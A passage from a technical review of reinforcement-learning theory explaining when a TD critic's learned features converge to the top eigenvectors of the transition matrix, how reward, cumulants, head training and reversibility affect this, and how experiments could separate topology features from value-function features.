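| Values of several policies | 0 | SR of the average policy × a random mixture of the policies' rewards | the average policy's P |
| Values at several discounts | 0 | SR at the average discount × rεᵀ | P |

Surprisingly, the last two rows contain averages even though the heads are for different policies. With L policies and an equal share of the heads for each, every group's outer products sum to I/L, so the policies' transition matrices enter the feature equation only through their mean.

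If half of the heads in the corridor predicted values for an agent that always steps left and the other half for one that always steps right, the average of the two policies would be the random walk. The features would then follow the random walk's eigenvectors and would not distinguish the two policies. Likewise, heads at discounts of 0.9 and 0.99 would have the same effect on the direction of the features as heads at 0.945.

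Lyle attributes this to every task acting on the same feature directions and pulling each of them towards the average target. The remedy is to initialise the heads for different tasks in perpendicular subspaces. If one group of heads uses only features 1 to 5 and another uses only features 6 to 10, each set of features follows the equation for its own policy.

Shared features are necessary for any such influence. Lyle also proves that in one standard limit of infinitely wide networks, the heads evolve independently, so extra prediction tasks don't affect how the network learns the main value function. The networks in most deep agents are small enough for tasks to interfere with one another.

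### What happens when the heads are allowed to learn

Lyle and Rowland simulated the equations in a four-room grid of 105 states with a uniformly random policy, no reward and 10 features. They ran the simulation with 1, 20 and 200 heads, both frozen and trained, and started the features from either random numbers or the outputs of a random two-layer network. They compared the features with each eigenvector of P at t = 100, or at an earlier time if the features had reached zero by then.

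| Heads | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Features hardly moved | Features hardly moved |
| 20 or 200 | Smooth eigenvectors | Eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue |

The frozen runs with many heads did what the theorem predicts. With 20 trained heads, one feature soon resembled a smooth eigenvector, but then converged to the most jagged one, which alternates between neighbouring cells like a chessboard. If the run had been stopped early, the feature would have looked like a map of the rooms.

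This is hard to square with the equations. With zero reward, let c be the list of amounts in which the K features contain an eigenvector of P with real eigenvalue λ. Then

dc/dt = −(1 − γλ)Sc,

whether or not the heads learn. S never has negative eigenvalues, so the length of c can only shrink, and the factor 1 − γλ is largest for the most jagged pattern. For a single feature, S is just a number, and the jagged patterns must always fade faster than the smooth ones. With ten features, S can also rotate them into one another as the heads change, so this argument doesn't rule the result out. Numerical error is another possible cause, since it can dominate features that are close to zero. Lyle and Rowland leave the explanation to future work, and a single simulated grid is thin evidence that trained heads favour jagged features in general.

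The one-head result has a simple explanation. Suppose the head is frozen, and let V(t) be its prediction at time t. Then

Φ(t) = Φ(0) + (V(t) − V(0))wᵀ / |w|²,

where |w|² is the sum of the squared head weights. Training adds only one pattern to the features, the change in the prediction, which each feature receives in proportion to its head weight. Nine of the ten independent combinations of features keep their random starting values forever.

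An ordinary critic is much closer to this case than to the theorem's. It typically has hundreds of features and a single head, or one head per action. Its head learns, so the pattern δ can be added in different proportions at different times, and more than one combination of features can change. But at any moment a single head still moves all the features along the same pattern, which contains the reward. The frozen-head theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the top K eigenvectors in such a critic. It applies better to agents with many extra prediction heads, although those heads learn too. Later work drops the frozen heads. Tang and Munos, and Le Lan and colleagues, prove results for heads that adapt to the features. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small neural critic whose hidden weights and heads change together.

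## What do features converge to when the heads learn too?

Two papers from 2023 replace the frozen heads with heads that adapt to the features. Suppose that the critic has M heads and that each one predicts its own cumulant. Let G be the matrix of cumulants, with one row per state and one column per head, and let W hold the head weights, again with one column per head. An ordinary critic is the case M = 1, with the reward as the only column of G. Training may also update some states more often than others, so let Ξ be a diagonal matrix that lists each state's share of the updates. The average TD errors now form a matrix too:

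Δ = G + γPΦW − ΦW

Features and heads then change together:

dΦ/dt = αΞΔWᵀ
dW/dt = βΦᵀΞΔ

### What joint training always improves

TD learning is a semi-gradient method, so in general its updates don't follow the slope of any error function. Tang and Munos prove that they do if the chain is reversible and Ξ contains the agent's long-run visit frequencies. For a single head with value error e = Φw − V, the function is

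J = ½eᵀΞ(I − γP)e,

and with several heads it is the sum over all of them. A little algebra turns J into something easier to read:

J = ½(1 − γ) × (mean squared error) + ¼γ × (mean squared change in the error over one step)

In the corridor at γ = 0.9, J is 0.05 for an error of 1 in every state and 0.82 for an error with the same mean square along the most jagged eigenvector. J therefore gives little weight to the smooth errors that a table takes longest to remove.

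The proof compares the matrices that multiply the value errors in the TD update and in the true gradient of J. Because G = (I − γP)V, the TD errors are the value errors multiplied by −(I − γP), so the matrix in the TD update is A = Ξ(I − γP). The matrix in the gradient is the average of A and its transpose. Each entry of ΞP is the long-run frequency of one step, such as the step from state 2 to state 3. In a reversible chain, that frequency equals the frequency of the step back, so ΞP is symmetric, A equals its transpose, and the two updates are the same.

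J therefore falls until both updates are zero, for any learning rates and any number of heads. Tang and Munos also simulated 100 random environments that very probably weren't reversible. J still tended to fall, though not at every moment. It fell faster when the heads' learning rate was ten times the features' than when the rates were equal, and fastest when the heads were set to their best fit at every step.

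Unlike the frozen-head theorem, this result covers an ordinary critic with one head and a reward, but it only guarantees something about the critic's predictions. For example, a critic whose only feature is the value function has J = 0, and that feature is as specific to the reward as a feature can be. A result about the features requires stronger assumptions.

### Heads that always fit best

Suppose that the heads learn so much faster than the features that they are always at their best fit. For TD learning, this means that no feature is correlated with the remaining TD errors:

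ΦᵀΞΔ = 0

This is called a two-timescale analysis. It removes W as an independent variable, because the best-fitting heads can be computed from Φ:

W = (ΦᵀΞ(I − γP)Φ)⁻¹ΦᵀΞG

It also fixes the lengths of the features and the angles between them. Multiplying the feature update by Φᵀ gives αΦᵀΞΔWᵀ, which is zero because ΦᵀΞΔ is zero. Every change to the features is therefore perpendicular to all the features, so ΦᵀΦ stays constant. Its diagonal holds the features' squared lengths, and its other entries hold their dot products. The features can rotate together through the space of patterns, but they cannot shrink to zero or merge into one direction, as they did with frozen heads and no reward. This part of the argument doesn't need a reversible chain or any condition on the cumulants.

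For finite learning rates, the same two equations imply that

ΦᵀΦ/α − WWᵀ/β

is constant. With β = 10α, ΦᵀΦ changes by a tenth as much as WWᵀ does. With equal rates the protection is weak, and features can shrink for as long as the heads shrink with them.

As a practical example of such fast heads, Tang and Munos point to an agent that Levine and colleagues built in 2017, which fitted its last layer by least squares on top of features learned by gradient descent. In their own Atari agents, however, they trained all layers at the same learning rate. Raising the rate for the heads usually hurt performance, because the heads then corrected most of the error and left the layers below with less to learn from.

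### Training as principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to summarise data by the few perpendicular directions in which they vary most. Tang and Munos show that a critic with fast heads performs a version of PCA on the SR if P is symmetric and the cumulants satisfy GGᵀ = I, meaning that they are equally strong in every direction. In the simplest example, G = I, each head predicts the discounted number of visits to one state, and together the heads predict the whole SR.

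Progress is measured by the trace objective,

f(Φ) = trace of Φᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹Φ,

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the features are K eigenvectors of length 1, f is the sum of their SR eigenvalues. Among all sets of K perpendicular features of length 1, f is largest for those that span the top K eigenvectors. The theorem states that f never falls during training and rises strictly as long as the features are moving. Since ΦᵀΦ is constant, features that start out perpendicular with length 1 remain so, and training pushes f towards its PCA maximum without any explicit constraint.

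The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Let cᵢ be the amount of eigenvector vᵢ in it. The squares of these amounts add up to 1, so they can serve as weights in an average. Write λ̄ for the feature's average eigenvalue under these weights. Substituting the best-fitting heads into the feature update gives, in suitable units of time,

dcᵢ/dt = γ(λᵢ − λ̄)cᵢ / (1 − γλ̄)².

Each component grows if its eigenvalue is above the feature's current average and shrinks if it is below. The rate at which f rises is proportional to the average of 1/(1 − γλᵢ) minus the reciprocal of the average of 1 − γλᵢ. For positive numbers, the average of the reciprocals is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average, so f cannot fall. Tang and Munos reach the same conclusion for several features by writing the rate as a sum of squares.

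In the corridor, a feature that starts as a spike in state 1 has an average eigenvalue of 0.5. The constant and the slow mode have eigenvalues above this average (1 and 0.707), so they grow while the other two patterns shrink. Once the average rises above 0.707, the slow mode shrinks too, so a single feature ends up constant.

With two features, a slow mode survives. Suppose the features start as spikes in states 1 and 4, as in the earlier example with frozen heads, and four heads learn to predict the SR. The trace objective rises from 7.94 to its maximum of 12.75. The first feature converges to (0.82, 0.54, 0.16, −0.11) and the second to its mirror image. Their sum is constant across states, and their difference is proportional to the slow mode. Weights of about 0.7 and −0.7 are enough to read out the slow mode, whereas the frozen-head example needed enormous weights after the features had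 faded.

Neither final feature is an eigenvector, though. Training determines the span of the features, but the individual features within it depend on the starting point. Plotted separately, both features would appear as lopsided slopes, and neither would be constant.

### How many cumulants are enough?

The condition GGᵀ = I can hold exactly only if there are at least as many heads as states, because the rank of GGᵀ is at most the number of heads. Tang and Munos prove that suitably scaled random cumulants with mean zero satisfy the condition in the limit of infinitely many heads. They then test how the dynamics behave with far fewer heads.

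They generated 100 environments of 30 states each and gave the critic two features and 1, 2, 4 or 8 random rewards. Each transition matrix was 95% a random permutation, in which every state leads to exactly one other, and 5% random noise. These matrices are far from symmetric, so the test broke both conditions of the theorem. They scored the features by the trace objective, divided by the largest value two perpendicular features could reach. The score usually rose but sometimes dipped. With more rewards, the median score rose faster and ended higher. It ended above 0.8 with 8 rewards, and they considered the features very good even with 4.

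The constant pattern accounts for much of these scores, which makes them less impressive than they look. No pattern contributes more to the trace objective than the constant, so in these environments the constant alone gives at least half of the maximum score for two features, and in the corridor it gives 78%. A critic there whose features spanned the constant and the most jagged pattern would score 0.83 without representing the slow mode at all. The test is good evidence that more cumulants help, but it can't show that the second feature represents a slow mode. A measure that left out the constant would have been more informative.

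### Where can the features come to rest?

Le Lan and colleagues ask the question from the other end. They allow any transition matrix, any cumulants and any state weights, and look for the features at which training stops. If the K features are independent and the matrix inverted in the formula for the best-fitting heads is indeed invertible, the features at rest must span an invariant subspace of

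(I − γP)⁻¹GGᵀΞ.

The derivation takes two steps. At rest, the head update is zero, which puts the heads at their best fit. Substituting these heads into the condition that the feature update is zero too, and rearranging, gives

(I − γP)⁻¹GGᵀΞΦ = ΦB

for some K-by-K matrix B. The right-hand side contains only combinations of the features, so the matrix on the left maps the features' span into itself.

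Read from right to left, the formula weights each state by its share of the updates, mixes states according to how similar their cumulants are, and uses the SR to spread the result along the transitions. If G = I and all states have equal weight, the formula reduces to a multiple of the SR, which has the same invariant subspaces as P. Tang and Munos obtain the same set of resting points for symmetric P and also show that every such invariant subspace is a resting point.

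Other cumulants change the resting points. Suppose the corridor's critic predicts visits to each state, but the cumulant for state 4 is three times as strong as the others. The leading eigenvector of the matrix then changes from a constant vector to (0.47, 0.55, 0.71, 1.00), which looks a lot like the value function for a reward in state 4. Updating state 4 nine times as often as each other state would change the matrix in the same way. So even with many heads, a critic's features can depend on what it predicts. They depend on the transitions alone only if the cumulants, after weighting, treat all states alike. A single reward, where G has only one column, is furthest from this condition.

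A designer might get the same features from a small number of well-chosen cumulants. Le Lan and colleagues find that M cumulants preserve the top M-dimensional subspace under TD if they are orthonormal and themselves span an invariant subspace of the SR. To choose such cumulants for the top subspace, however, the designer would already have to know the patterns that training is supposed to discover.

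### Every resting point but the top one is unstable

With G = I and uniform weights, any K eigenvectors of P span a resting point. In the corridor, two features could rest at the constant and the slow mode, or at the two most jagged patterns. Le Lan and colleagues prove that every choice other than the top K eigenvectors is unstable, so a small disturbance can drive the features away from it. Their proof assumes that the heads stay at their best fit and that P has real eigenvalues, a full set of eigenvectors, and a gap between the Kth eigenvalue and the next. P doesn't have to be symmetric.

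The one-feature formula above already contains the idea. At rest on an eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ, the feature's average eigenvalue is λⱼ, so a small admixture of vᵢ changes at the rate

γ(λᵢ − λⱼ) / (1 − γλⱼ)².

This is positive whenever vᵢ ranks higher. If the corridor's feature is the pattern with eigenvalue 0, a small added amount of the constant grows at rate 0.9 and a small amount of the slow mode grows at rate 0.64, while a small amount of the most jagged pattern decays. For K features that contain a lower eigenvector but lack a higher one, the proof shows that some small addition of a missing higher eigenvector must grow.

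Le Lan and colleagues describe this as a step towards proving convergence, but two gaps remain. The features might keep circling without coming to rest, and training from a random start might still end at a wrong resting point, because even an unstable point attracts some starting positions. If P is symmetric, the trace objective rules out circling, since it rises whenever the features move and so cannot return to an earlier value. The remaining step in that case is to prove that the bad starting positions have probability zero. This looks like the easier part, although neither paper proves it. If some eigenvalues are complex, there may be no top subspace with the right number of dimensions, and the features may never settle.

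The numerical tests agree with the theory. Le Lan and colleagues drew 30 random 50-state transition matrices with real eigenvalues, used G = I and trained three features for 100,000 steps, computing the best-fitting heads exactly at each step. The features converged to the top invariant subspace of P under TD learning and to the span of the top left singular vectors of the SR under Monte Carlo learning. These subspaces differ when P isn't symmetric. The results suggest that convergence is typical, but they don't show how a critic that learns from samples behaves, because the updates used the true P and ideal heads.

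In the four-room comparison of random cumulants, normal cumulants rescaled to equal length did better than plain ones, so differences in strength between cumulants hurt TD learning. Random indicator functions, which are 1 in some states and 0 in the others, did well for many numbers of cumulants, although they were the worst kind for Monte Carlo learning. The matrix GGᵀ helps explain why orthogonal cumulants worked best and plain normal ones worst. With a full set of orthogonal cumulants, GGᵀ is the identity. With as many plain normal cumulants as states, its eigenvalues range from nearly 0 to about four times their mean, so some directions count for far more than others.

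### Is bootstrapping still the cause?

With a single table, the error turned towards the top eigenvectors only because of bootstrapping, and Monte Carlo learning showed no such effect. This is no longer true with many cumulants and heads that learn. In the 50-state tests with symmetric P, TD and Monte Carlo learning converged to the same features, as Le Lan and colleagues had predicted for any full set of orthogonal cumulants.

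The common cause is that three features cannot represent 50 different value functions exactly, so training keeps the patterns that reduce the total error most. These are the slow patterns, because the SR amplifies them in each value function, whatever the cumulant. A network that has to predict enough varied signals will therefore learn topology features even if it never bootstraps.

Bootstrapping still affects the result when P is not symmetric, and so does the stop-gradient. Residual-gradient methods also let the gradient flow through the target. With G = I, uniform weights and best-fitting heads, any K independent features give the same error under these methods, so the methods do not favor slow modes over jagged patterns or random features.

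### Why did a simulation with trained heads find the most jagged pattern?

These results favour the top eigenvectors, but in the zero-reward simulation by Lyle and Rowland, critics with many trained heads ended up at the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. Reversibility is not the difference, since their agent walked at random on a grid. The assumptions that differ are these:

- **Cumulants.** The trace and instability theorems need cumulants that are equally strong in all directions. In the simulation, every cumulant was zero.
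- **Speed of the heads.** The theorems keep the heads at their best fit. In the simulation, the heads learned at a finite speed alongside the features.
- **Size of the features.** Best-fitting heads keep ΦᵀΦ constant. In the simulation, features could shrink to zero.

The simulation has no cumulants, which alone puts it outside the theorems. With nothing to predict, the best-fitting heads are zero, and the features then receive no updates. Everything in the simulation happened while the heads were still approaching zero, a phase that a two-timescale analysis leaves out. The simulation therefore doesn't contradict the theorems, but they don't explain it.

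One effect does work in favour of jagged patterns. Without cumulants, the heads follow

dW/dt = −βΦᵀΞ(I − γP)ΦW,

so their weights shrink fastest on jagged features. Once the heads ignore a feature, it stops fading, while smoother features continue to fade. But this effect seems too weak to account for the result. Take a purely smooth feature and a purely jagged one of equal size, let unrelated heads of equal total strength read them, and set α = β. Because ΦᵀΦ − WWᵀ is constant, the jagged feature can at best end up as large as the smooth one, never larger. In the simulation, each of the ten features began as a mixture of many patterns, and no one has shown what the equations do in that case. Neither of the 2023 analyses takes the question up, so there is still no full explanation.

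Heads that learn lead to slow modes in a critic's features when they have many different cumulants to predict. When rewards are absent or very rare and the critic has no other prediction tasks, these theorems give no reason to expect smooth features.

### Predicting features instead of values

Self-predictive learning needs neither rewards nor cumulants, because it trains features to predict the next state's features. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed it with a linear predictor that is always at its best fit and a stop-gradient on the target. Features that are zero everywhere would be perfectly predictable but useless. Training cannot reach them because ΦᵀΦ is constant here too. If P is symmetric and the features start out perpendicular with length 1, the sum of the squared entries of ΦᵀPΦ never falls. This measure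 is largest for the K eigenvectors with the largest *absolute* eigenvalues, so in the corridor the most jagged pattern ranks equally with the slow mode. Training may also stop short of the maximum. In a two-state environment where the agent switches state with probability 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8. For a single feature, the measure is 1 at the first eigenvector and 0.64 at the second, but it drops to zero at certain mixtures in between. A feature that starts near the second eigenvector therefore converges to it instead of the first. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly concludes only that the features converge to some resting point. In 100 random environments, Tang and colleagues saw the measure rise smoothly for symmetric P. For other P it also rose substantially, though not always steadily or all the way to the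 maximum.

### Assumptions and conclusions

"Best fit" in the table means that the heads, or the predictor, are always at their best fit to the current features.

| Source | Heads | Transitions | Cumulants | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyle and Rowland, theorem | Many, random, frozen | Real eigenvalues of different magnitudes | Zero | Features vanish while their span turns towards the top K eigenvectors |
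| Lyle and Rowland, simulation | 20 or 200, trained | Random walk in four rooms | Zero | Features approach the most jagged eigenvector; unexplained |
| Tang and Munos | Any number, any learning rate | Reversible | Any | A weighted value error never rises; the features could be anything |
| Tang and Munos | Best fit | Any | Any | ΦᵀΦ is constant, so features cannot collapse |
| Tang and Munos | Best fit | Symmetric | GGᵀ = I | The trace objective never falls; its maximum is the top K eigenvectors |
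| Le Lan and colleagues | Best fit | Any, if the best fit is unique | Any | Independent features at rest span an invariant subspace of (I − γP)⁻¹GGᵀΞ |
| Le Lan and colleagues | Best fit | Real eigenvalues, full set of eigenvectors, uniform state weights | G = I | Every choice of K eigenvectors except the top K is unstable; convergence not proved |
| Tang and colleagues | Best fit (linear predictor of features) | Symmetric, uniform state weights | None | An objective that is largest for the top K absolute eigenvalues never falls |

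## What does the theory predict for a critic with a single reward?

Most critics have one head and predict one reward. The resting-point formula of Le Lan and colleagues covers them too. G becomes a single column, the reward r, and the matrix becomes

(I − γP)⁻¹rrᵀΞ = V(Ξr)ᵀ,

since (I − γP)⁻¹r is the value function V. This matrix has rank one, which means that its output is always a multiple of the same pattern. Multiplying any pattern f by it gives V times the number rᵀΞf. That number is the overlap between f and the reward, with each state weighted by its share of the updates.

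At rest, the features must span a subspace that this matrix maps into itself. There are two ways to satisfy this:

- The span contains V.
- Every feature has zero overlap with r, so the matrix maps all of them to zero.

The update rule, δwᵀ, gives the same answer more directly. The features all stop changing only if δ is zero in every state, in which case the prediction equals V, or if every head weight is zero. The best-fitting head weights are all zero only when no feature overlaps with r.

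This is a corollary of the general formula, so it inherits the same assumptions of independent features and a unique best-fitting head.

In a reversible chain, the value error J determines which case occurs. A critic whose features have no overlap with the reward r predicts zero everywhere, which gives it the highest J possible for a critic with a best-fitting head. Tang and Munos proved that training never raises J. If the features overlap with r at all when training starts, J is already below that maximum, so they can only stop changing once their span contains V. In the corridor, a single feature that starts as a spike in state 1 has no overlap with a reward in state 4, so its best-fitting head weight is zero and the feature never changes. If it starts with even a small component in state 4, it turns into V.

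### What happens to the other directions?

V takes up one direction in the span of the features, and in the value-as-feature solution of Bellemare and colleagues it is the only direction. Once the prediction of a critic with K features equals V, every TD error is zero and training stops changing the critic, whatever the other K − 1 directions contain. With 512 features, the other 511 directions could depend only on their starting values and the path that training took.

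In the corridor, a single reward only partly determines what two features span. If their span contains V, its subspace overlap with the constant and the slow mode can be anything from 0.495 to 0.995, depending on the span's other direction. Features that start at the top two eigenvectors don't stay there, because those eigenvectors reproduce V only approximately and training on the remaining TD error moves the features away.

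With many cumulants, there were more value functions than the features could represent, so the top eigenvectors were a compromise between them. An ordinary critic has more features than heads, so it can store every value function exactly.

The spare directions may still be useful during training. Lyle and Rowland point out that having V in the span is not enough for efficient learning, because a bootstrapping critic must also represent its intermediate estimates of V. But nothing in the equations forces the features to keep those estimates afterwards. An untrained network can also compute fairly smooth functions of its input, so some spare directions may look like slow modes before training begins. Checking an untrained copy would therefore help show whether a slow mode found in a trained critic came from training.

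### Why V looks like a map anyway

Even a critic that has learned nothing but V can appear to contain a map. The reason is an expansion that Petrik (2007), in *An Analysis of Laplacian Methods for Value Function Approximation in MDPs*, used to explain why proto-value functions work. Write the reward as a mixture of the eigenvectors of P in amounts c₁, c₂, …. Then

V = c₁v₁/(1 − γλ₁) + c₂v₂/(1 − γλ₂) + …

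When P is symmetric and the eigenvectors have length 1, each c is the dot product of the reward and the corresponding eigenvector. The reward determines c, and the factor 1/(1 − γλ) is the eigenvector's SR eigenvalue.

In the corridor with the reward in state 4, the amounts of the modes in V were 5.0, −1.80, 0.50 and −0.17 at γ = 0.9. Excluding the constant mode, the slow mode accounts for 57% of the squared variation in the reward and 92% of that in V. With the narrow door, its share in V rises to 97%. A smooth feature that tracks the agent's position therefore doesn't prove that the critic has learned a reward-free map, because V alone would look much the same.

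A higher discount factor strengthens the resemblance, but only up to a point:

| γ | Constant's share of V | Slow mode's share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 99.8% | 95% |

At γ = 0, V equals the reward. As γ approaches 1, the slow mode's share of the rest levels off at about 95%. The reward still determines the remaining 5%, as well as the sign and size of the slow mode.

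In the corridor, a feature of length 1 proportional to the value function V contributes 9.09 to the trace objective, 71% of the maximum for two features. A critic can therefore score well by learning its value function, which may explain why the objective tended to rise in the tests by Tang and Munos even when the critic had only one random reward to predict.

But V doesn't have to be smooth. If c is zero for a slow mode, V doesn't contain that mode at any discount factor below 1. Petrik tested this in a grid of two 10-by-10 rooms under a random policy, changing only the reward. One reward was smooth, another was perpendicular to the top 40 eigenvectors, and a third was perpendicular to the top 190. Under the third reward, V contained none of those 190 eigenvectors. The usual method, which adds eigenvectors in order of eigenvalue, did worst on this reward, while each of the three other methods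 in the comparison did best on it. One of those three used the same eigenvectors but ranked them by their amount in V.

*The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) shows that approximating values with a fixed set of smooth eigenvectors gives an error of at most 1/(1 − γ) times a bound on the error in reconstructing the reward. A smooth reward needs few eigenvectors and a jagged one needs many, so no small fixed set works for every reward.

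### How could an experiment separate the two?

Training a second critic with the reward at the other end of the corridor is a poor way to tell topology features from reward-specific ones. The new value function is the mirror image of the old one, with a slow mode of the same size and opposite sign. After their constant parts are removed, the two value functions have a squared correlation of 0.74. Two critics that had each learned only their own value function would therefore seem to have both learned the corridor's topology.

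A reward of 1 at both ends works better because the values are then 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and the slow mode cancels out exactly. If a critic trained on this reward has a strong slow mode that its untrained copy lacked, V cannot be the source. If the slow mode appears only in the critic with a reward at one end, it probably came from V.

The general test is to look for a slow mode that has no overlap with the reward, and sometimes one environment with one reward is enough. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) uses a four-by-four grid called Column World, where the agent earns a reward for entering a cell in the rightmost column. If the agent walks at random and stays put when it hits a wall, P has two slow modes with the same eigenvalue, 0.854. One varies from left to right and the other from top to bottom. A map of the grid needs both modes, but the top-to-bottom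 mode has zero overlap with the reward and so is absent from V. A critic that represents columns but not rows has probably learned its reward. If training has also added rows, the critic has learned something that its final predictions don't need.

Lehnert and colleagues wanted features that leave out the rows. In their "reward-predictive" representation, two states share a code only if every sequence of actions leads to the same expected sequence of rewards from both. Their algorithm starts with all states in one cluster, splits it by immediate reward, and then keeps splitting clusters whose states lead to different clusters in the future. The result depends on both the reward and the transitions, so it neither describes all the transitions nor simply reproduces V.

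### Bases that grow out of the reward

V can also be written without eigenvectors:

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

The patterns r, Pr, P²r, … form a Krylov basis. In the corridor with a reward in state 4, the first four are (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (0.125, 0.125, 0.375, 0.375). The reward spreads backwards one state at a time and becomes smoother. Petrik describes Krylov vectors as capturing short-term behaviour and eigenvectors as capturing long-term behaviour, and combines the two in one basis.

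The corridor is small enough to compare all three. The table gives the squared error of the best approximation to V, summed over the four states, at γ = 0.9. The combined basis starts with the constant and then adds r, Pr and so on.

| Features | Top eigenvectors | Krylov basis | Constant plus Krylov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.51 | 12.76 | 3.51 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 5.85 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 2.35 | 0.06 |
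| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the Krylov basis's disadvantage comes from lacking the constant vector. In Petrik's two-room grid, with the smooth reward and γ = 0.99, eigenvectors were better than the plain Krylov basis for the first ten vectors and clearly worse after that. Computing 50 Krylov vectors took 0.24 seconds, compared with 2.99 seconds for 50 eigenvectors.

Bellman error basis functions produce the same patterns through a procedure closer to TD learning. It starts with r as the only feature, fits the head, computes the remaining TD error in each state, and adds that error as the next feature. In the corridor, the first feature is a spike in state 4. After fitting, the only remaining error is in state 3, so the next feature is a spike there, and later features are spikes in states 2 and 1. Parr, Painter-Wakefield and colleagues, in *Analyzing Feature Generation for Value-Function Approximation*,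 showed that features built this way are orthogonal and provably tighten bounds on the approximation error. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, include a proof by Petrik that k of these features span the same space as the first k Krylov vectors.

An ordinary critic's features also move along the pattern of TD errors, but training adds this pattern to existing features instead of creating a new feature. If the critic's first predictions are close to zero, its TD errors are close to r, so the first pattern added to its features is the reward. Later errors add Pr and terms with higher powers of P, along with traces of the starting features. This analogy, which is not a theorem, suggests that a single-reward critic's features build up from the reward, at least early in training.

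Parr and colleagues also split the TD error that remains after fitting into two parts. Reward error measures how badly the features predict the immediate reward, and feature error measures how badly they predict their own values one step later. Eigenvectors have only reward error, because Pv = λv means they predict their own next values exactly. Bellman error basis functions include r, which leaves only feature error.

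When V is the only feature, the two errors cancel exactly. The best multiple of V predicts a reward of 0.55 in the corridor's state 4, where the true reward is 1, and 0.21 in state 1, where it is 0. V predicts its own next value just as badly, with errors in the opposite direction. A critic can therefore predict values perfectly even though its features contain no good model of either the reward or the transitions.

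Reward error was the main weakness of reward-blind eigenvectors in the experiments by Parr and colleagues. On a chain of 50 states, these eigenvectors did poorly because a small number of them could not reproduce the reward. In a version of blackjack with γ = 0.999, proto-value functions added in their usual order did not match the reward until the very last ones were added. A critic has to reduce such errors to fit its target, so a jagged reward pushes it away from the top eigenvectors.

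### The default and terminal representations

Other methods build the reward into the matrix itself. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse one such matrix, the default representation (DR), which Piray and Daw proposed in a neuroscience study. It is

Z = [diag(exp(−r/τ)) − P]⁻¹,

where τ is a positive constant, P describes a fixed default policy, and every reward before the end of an episode is negative. To compare it with the SR, consider all the paths from state s to state s′. The SR adds up their probabilities after multiplying each by γ for every step. The DR multiplies each probability by exp(total reward/τ) instead, so costly paths count for less.

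If every step has the same negative reward, that reward acts as a discount. With τ = 1, a reward of −0.105 per step multiplies a path's weight by 0.9 at each step, just as γ = 0.9 does. Tse and colleagues prove that the SR and the DR have the same eigenvectors in this case.

The eigenvectors differ when some states have lower rewards than others. Suppose that state 2 of the corridor has a reward of −0.693, which halves a path's weight, and the other three states have −0.105. The SR's top eigenvector is still constant, but the DR's is (0.33, 0.25, 0.55, 0.73). It is lowest at state 2, and state 1 is also low because every path from there to the right crosses state 2. Tse and colleagues found the same effect in four grid environments where ordinary steps had a reward of −1 and hazard tiles had −20. The SR's top eigenvectors reflected distance in steps, while the DR's also reflected where the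 hazards were. Finding such an eigenvector used to require computing the whole DR first, but *DROGO* (2026) trains a network to output it directly from coordinates or pixels.

The block of the DR matrix Z that covers nonterminal states depends on the rewards at those states, but not on the rewards at terminal states, where episodes end. If only the terminal rewards change, an agent can reuse that block to calculate the best values for the new goals.

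Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, keep only the part of this information that concerns the ends of episodes. Their matrix has one row per non-terminal state and one column per terminal state, and each entry sums the reward-weighted paths from the row's state to the column's. For a maze with 100 ordinary states and 2 exits, it has 200 entries, while the full DR has 10,404. They prove that if the best exit's reward is high enough, the DR's top eigenvector is built from that exit's column. Such an eigenvector describes the routes to one goal, so a pattern can be an eigenvector of a matrix and still depend on the reward.

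Training an ordinary critic by TD does not automatically produce either representation, but they show that "map" and "value function" are not the only possibilities. If a critic's features followed the layout but dipped around hazards, comparing them only with the eigenvectors of P would miss part of the structure.

### The reward also changes P

So far P has been fixed, but it changes whenever an agent improves its policy. Lehnert and colleagues describe the SR as independent of the reward's details but dependent on the policy that the reward produced. If the reward moves to a part of the environment that the agent rarely visited, the agent has to relearn the SR, even though the environment's layout hasn't changed.

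Suppose the corridor's agent has learned to seek the reward in state 4 and steps right with probability 0.9. The second-largest eigenvalue falls from 0.707 to 0.424, and its eigenvector becomes (0.94, 0.34, 0.06, −0.01). Under the random walk, this eigenvector fell steadily from one end of the corridor to the other. Now nearly all of the change is on the left, and states 3 and 4, where the agent spends almost all of its time, have nearly the same value.

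This is still a topology feature by the definition used here, because it depends only on P, but the reward shaped that P. An experiment that compares two rewards therefore has to train both critics on the same fixed policy, because even pure topology features will differ if each agent learns its own policy. Comparing a trained critic's features with the eigenvectors of a random walk can also mislead, because the features may follow the P of the policy the agent has learned.

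## What changes when the environment cannot be run backwards?

Several of the results so far require P to be symmetric or at least reversible, including the link between eigenvalues and smoothness and the guarantee that the trace objective never decreases. Many tasks used to train agents don't meet this condition.

A Markov chain is reversible if its long-run transitions have the same statistics forwards and backwards in time. *Bounds on Spectral Gaps for Non-Reversible Markov Chains* (Lamperski, 2026) gives this condition in matrix form. Let D be the diagonal matrix of long-run visit frequencies, all of them positive. The time-reversed chain has transition matrix D⁻¹PᵀD, and the original chain is reversible exactly when this equals P.

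A uniformly random walk over two-way links is always reversible, even though its transition matrix P is often not symmetric. Lyle and Rowland point out that an agent in a state with two neighbours moves to each with probability 1/2, while an agent in a neighbouring state with three links moves back with probability only 1/3. The agent is in the three-link state 1.5 times as often, so it moves between the two states equally often in each direction, and the eigenvalues of P stay real.

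A purposeful policy can still pass the test. In the corridor, an agent that steps right with probability 0.9 crosses from state 2 to state 3 exactly as often as it crosses back, because it cannot cross rightward twice without returning in between. To break reversibility, the agent has to go around a loop more often in one direction than in the other.

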